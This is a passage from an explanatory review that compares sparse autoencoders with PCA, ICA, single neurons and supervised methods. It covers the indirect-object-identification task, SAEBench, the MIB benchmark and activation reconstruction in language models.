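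Makelov and colleagues describe two SAE features in one name-copying head, one that responded only to Ashley and another that covered 23 names, many of them beginning with E. They concluded that both kinds of training text mostly produced features for small, overlapping groups of names. Such a dictionary can still be good for editing, because if each name belongs to two groups, adding the two group features can pick out the name. A short list of patches therefore doesn't imply that the model has one unit per name, or that the SAE has found those units.

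SAE training can also miss information the model uses. In the part of one head that determines where it attends, the indirect object and the subject affected the prediction about equally. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs found features for up to 85% of the indirect objects but only about 10% of the subjects. The vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer, and shortening them led the SAEs to find more features for the subjects. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing the largest parts of an activation, which may not be the parts that matter most to the output.

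The supervised features are not a perfect standard either. Researchers chose the three attributes because they already understood the circuit, and Makelov and colleagues accept that an SAE might find a different but equally useful description. Their test is therefore better at showing how well a dictionary can control the model than at showing whether the dictionary's features are the units the model uses.

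## How PCA, ICA and single neurons have fared as rivals

ICA should be a stronger rival to SAEs than PCA is, because ICA, like SAEs, favours rarely active features. Cunningham and colleagues left ICA out of the patching experiment but compared it with SAEs on how easy the features were to explain. Other researchers have since tested SAEs against ICA, PCA and single neurons, though seldom on IOI.

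### The 2023 interpretability comparison

Cunningham and colleagues scored features from the residual stream of Pythia-70M with an automated procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and record how active the feature is at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments with the highest activations and ask it to explain what the feature responds to.
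3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Take the correlation between the predicted and actual activations as the feature's score.

Scores varied widely even among SAE features. In layer 1, a feature that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

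The main comparison used 150 features per method. In the early layers, SAE features scored well above principal components, independent components, random directions and the individual dimensions of the residual stream. ICA was the best of these alternatives. It roughly matched the SAE in layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues thought that SAEs might work less well in later layers, but also that the scoring method might be poorly suited to those layers. Later features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, and the scoring did not show GPT-4 that effect.

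The SAE's threshold, which keeps most features at zero, accounts for only a small fraction of its lead over PCA and ICA. This was tested by letting only K PCA or ICA directions be active at a time, with K set to the average number of active features in a comparable SAE. Dictionary size doesn't explain the lead either, since SAEs with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions also scored well.

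The amount of data is a more serious concern. ICA had only about 4 million activations, and one of the authors later said online that the SAEs had received 10 to 50 times more. The same author doubted that more data would help much, because ICA can find only a limited number of directions, but accepted that a better fit might beat their baseline.

The scores also depend on which fragments the test includes. In an earlier trial on layer 2, SAE features did no better than individual dimensions when the team scored high-activation and random fragments together. Some dimensions stayed high throughout a passage of numbers, so a vague explanation such as "numeric values" could distinguish that passage from a random one, even though it couldn't predict which tokens had the highest values. SAE features scored higher than individual dimensions when the team scored the two kinds of fragment separately.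 In the final paper, they still scored higher on random fragments alone, especially in the early layers.

This is reasonable evidence that SAE features were easier to explain than that set of ICA components, at least in the early layers of a small model. It doesn't show how ICA would perform in the patching experiment, because a feature can be easy to describe and still have no effect on which name the model predicts.

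### A better-fitted ICA

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) argues that researchers have underestimated ICA, partly because the 2023 comparison used a standard implementation that works poorly on language-model activations. The usual algorithm accepts a fit only once every component has stopped changing. It met this condition in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers when run on a million unprocessed activations per layer.

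Liu and Han first rescaled every activation to length one so that a few very large ones would not dominate, which raised the number of layers with a successful fit to 8. Accepting a layer once 95% of its components had settled raised that number to 10. For the remaining layers, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded. They did not test Pythia-70M, so it is unclear how much the same problem affected the 2023 baseline.

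They measured how far each direction was from a normal distribution by its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when extreme values are common. For a feature that is on with probability p, always at the same strength, it equals

1 / [p(1 − p)] − 6

Sparser features have higher excess kurtosis, at about 95 for a feature that is on for 1% of tokens and about 5 for one that is on for 10%. In all three models that Liu and Han studied (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base), SAE directions had higher kurtosis than random ones, although SAE training does not directly optimize for it. ICA directions had the highest kurtosis.

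High kurtosis may also make features look more interpretable. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needed to become active, and found that components with higher kurtosis tended to need less (rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). A component that responds to one word is easier to explain from a few examples than one that depends on a whole paragraph, so automated scores may favour methods that find word detectors. This matters for IOI because the model has to use the earlier part of the sentence to work out which name to predict.

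Human annotators found a usable label for 142 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. They did not label SAE features in the same way, so these figures don't show which method's features are easier to understand.

Liu and Han compared the methods directly using two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, measures how much information a few features contain. For example, the researcher picks the k features that best distinguish world news from other news, trains a simple classifier on those features alone, and checks its accuracy on new articles. The second, targeted probe perturbation, removes the N features most associated with one topic. If the features are good, removing them lowers the score of that topic's classifier without changing the scores of the others.

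| Test | ICA against PCA | ICA against public SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | ICA consistently ahead | Competitive |
| Perturbation, small to medium N | Not tested | ICA ahead |
| Perturbation, larger N | Not tested | SAEs catch up or lead |

Liu and Han published these results as curves. The probing scores are averages over eight datasets and two layers per model. On one layer of Gemma, they also tried SAEs with smaller dictionaries, which did worse than ICA. They attribute the SAEs' recovery at larger N to dictionary size, because removing the same number of components takes away a much larger share of ICA's smaller set.

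The perturbation result is the most relevant to the 2023 claim, because both concern how much a few edits can achieve. ICA did best when N was small, which is where SAEs should have done best if they generally isolated information in fewer features than older methods. So it is risky to assume that an SAE would have beaten a well-fitted ICA on IOI. But the test measures changes in separate classifiers, not in the model's next word, and Liu and Han caution against relying on it alone because it can be sensitive to its settings.

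### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether researchers can find and edit a particular variable inside a model. One of its tasks is addition. A model that adds digit by digit must carry a one to compute 17 + 25 = 42, but carries nothing for 30 + 47. If a set of features represents the carried digit, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32. The score is the percentage of such edits that produce the predicted answer.

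Mueller and colleagues chose the features by training a mask, a set of switches that determine which features to copy. Training adjusts the switches so that the edits have the predicted effect as often as possible. They used the same procedure for SAE features, principal components and the individual dimensions of the activation, which they call neurons. They also tested DAS, the supervised search for directions, and a baseline that copies the whole activation.

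The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. Higher is better.

| Variable | DAS | Single dimensions | PCA | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a school science question | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Answer to a question about an object's colour | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

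Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features were no better than single dimensions, and that DAS was the best method overall. In the two models on which they ran SAEs, single dimensions scored higher on average across layers in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes by only a point. At each method's best layer, SAEs scored higher in three of the 16 comparisons, by one point each time.

The results for SAEs and PCA were closer. PCA scored 8 to 17 points higher on the science questions, while SAEs scored 1 to 3 points higher on facts about cities. PCA did badly on the colour questions, perhaps because there were only about 100 examples for estimating its components.

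The benchmark has no SAE score for IOI. Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but ran this part of the IOI test only on GPT-2 Small. They did not test ICA on any task. They edited the four attention heads that steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name, and looked for two variables, which name was the subject and where it appeared. They measured each method by its mean squared error in predicting the gap between the edited model's scores for the two names, so a lower error is better.

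| Method | Subject's position | Subject's name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Single dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| PCA | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

PCA and single dimensions performed almost equally well. DAS had a clear advantage only for the subject's name. All the errors are fairly large, since even 2.08 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 in the log-odds between the two names.

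These results don't contradict the 2023 patching experiment, because the benchmark measures how accurate an edit is, not how few features it changes. A mask could reach a high score by copying hundreds of dimensions. The IOI test also concerns the repeated name inside a few attention heads, while Cunningham and colleagues changed the other name in the residual stream. The benchmark does show that when labelled examples are available to choose the features, an SAE's directions may offer no advantage over the activation's existing coordinates.

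A competition based on the benchmark later produced better supervised methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered two versions of DAS with added nonlinear steps. On Llama 3.1, the simpler version raised the average score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. For addition, it scored 53, against 54 for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may learn to compute a variable itself, even if the model doesn't represent it.

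The team did not enter either method for IOI. Other teams submitted IOI results, but in a separate part of the competition that compared ways of finding important connections between model components. Those scores do not measure how well SAEs or PCA perform.

### Regions and MLP neurons

PCA, ICA and SAEs all describe every activation with one shared set of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tried dropping that assumption. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the activation space into regions and learns a separate small set of directions for each. It approximates an activation in region k as

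x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z says how far to move along each one. One region in Llama 3.1 8B contained uses of the word "National". Moving along one of its local directions promoted words to do with sports leagues, and another promoted committees and congresses.

Shafran and colleagues tested the method on eight combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, choosing features with the same kind of mask. It beat SAEs on all eight and PCA on all but the colour questions on Llama, where it scored 70.5 and PCA scored 74.3. On the continent task it even slightly beat DAS, with 85.7 against 84.2 on Gemma and 81.6 against 81.1 on Llama.

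The comparison with SAEs was not entirely even, because Shafran and colleagues trained their method on examples from the benchmark, whereas the public SAEs had learned from general text. They also took the rivals' scores from Mueller and colleagues without rerunning them. Still, their method often led by a large margin on the city tasks. Using only the centres of the regions was enough for facts about cities, but it cut the score on Gemma from 80 to 39 on the colour questions, where the task was to find the position of the right answer. Shafran and colleagues did not test IOI, so it remains unknown whether regions or directions better describe names there.

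Single neurons may also be a stronger rival than the 2023 comparison suggested. Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAEs with individual dimensions of the residual stream, which have no special role. The neurons inside an MLP differ because the MLP expands the vector it reads and then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Rotating the expanded vector would change what the MLP computes, so there is some reason to expect useful information to line up with individual neurons.

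In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested these neurons on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For instance, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like", not "likes". They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 other pairs. They checked whether a set of neurons was sufficient by replacing all the other neurons with their average values, and whether it was necessary by replacing the set itself.

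About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two, which is stricter than the 2023 count, where a direction edited at every token is a single patch. Using the MLPs' compressed outputs instead required about 100 times as many units. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had often used those outputs to represent neurons, which made neurons look much worse than they were.

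With a better method of estimating each unit's importance, the neurons matched SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, since they are part of the model. A short list of important units is therefore not unique to SAEs, but the neurons on such a list may each have several meanings, because a small group of polysemantic neurons can still control a behaviour. Verb agreement involves only two options, singular and plural, so the result may not apply to choosing among many names.

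### Rebuilding activations and controlling behaviour

SAEs have a clearer advantage over PCA at rebuilding activations from a limited number of directions, but this is a different task from controlling what the model does. Suppose 95% of the variance in some activations has nothing to do with names and 5% comes from the name the model will predict. A dictionary that captures only the 95% rebuilds the activations well but can't change the model's prediction from Bob to Vanessa, while one that captures only the 5% can make that change even though it rebuilds the activations badly.

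Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how well SAEs and PCA reconstruct activations in models including a version of Pythia-70M. The SAEs used 64 features at a time. They beat two forms of PCA with the same number of components, one of which could choose different components for each activation. But the SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained, depending on the model.

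They set the first component aside because a few extremely large activations can make it account for nearly all the variance. In GPT-2 it accounted for 97%. An SAE that explained 99.6% of the total variance therefore missed 0.4 of the remaining 3 percentage points, or about 13% of the variance outside the first component. A high overall score can hide the loss of quite a lot of information, possibly including what a particular task needs.

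The same large activations can distort rankings of important features. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, which would make it hard to treat the top-ranked features as the model's own units. But in SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of feature strengths, the design that Cunningham and colleagues used, at least 95% of the top 50 features had a match in every model tested, including Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B. The 2023 ranking on Pythia-410M probably avoided this problem, although Delisle and Tan did not test that model.
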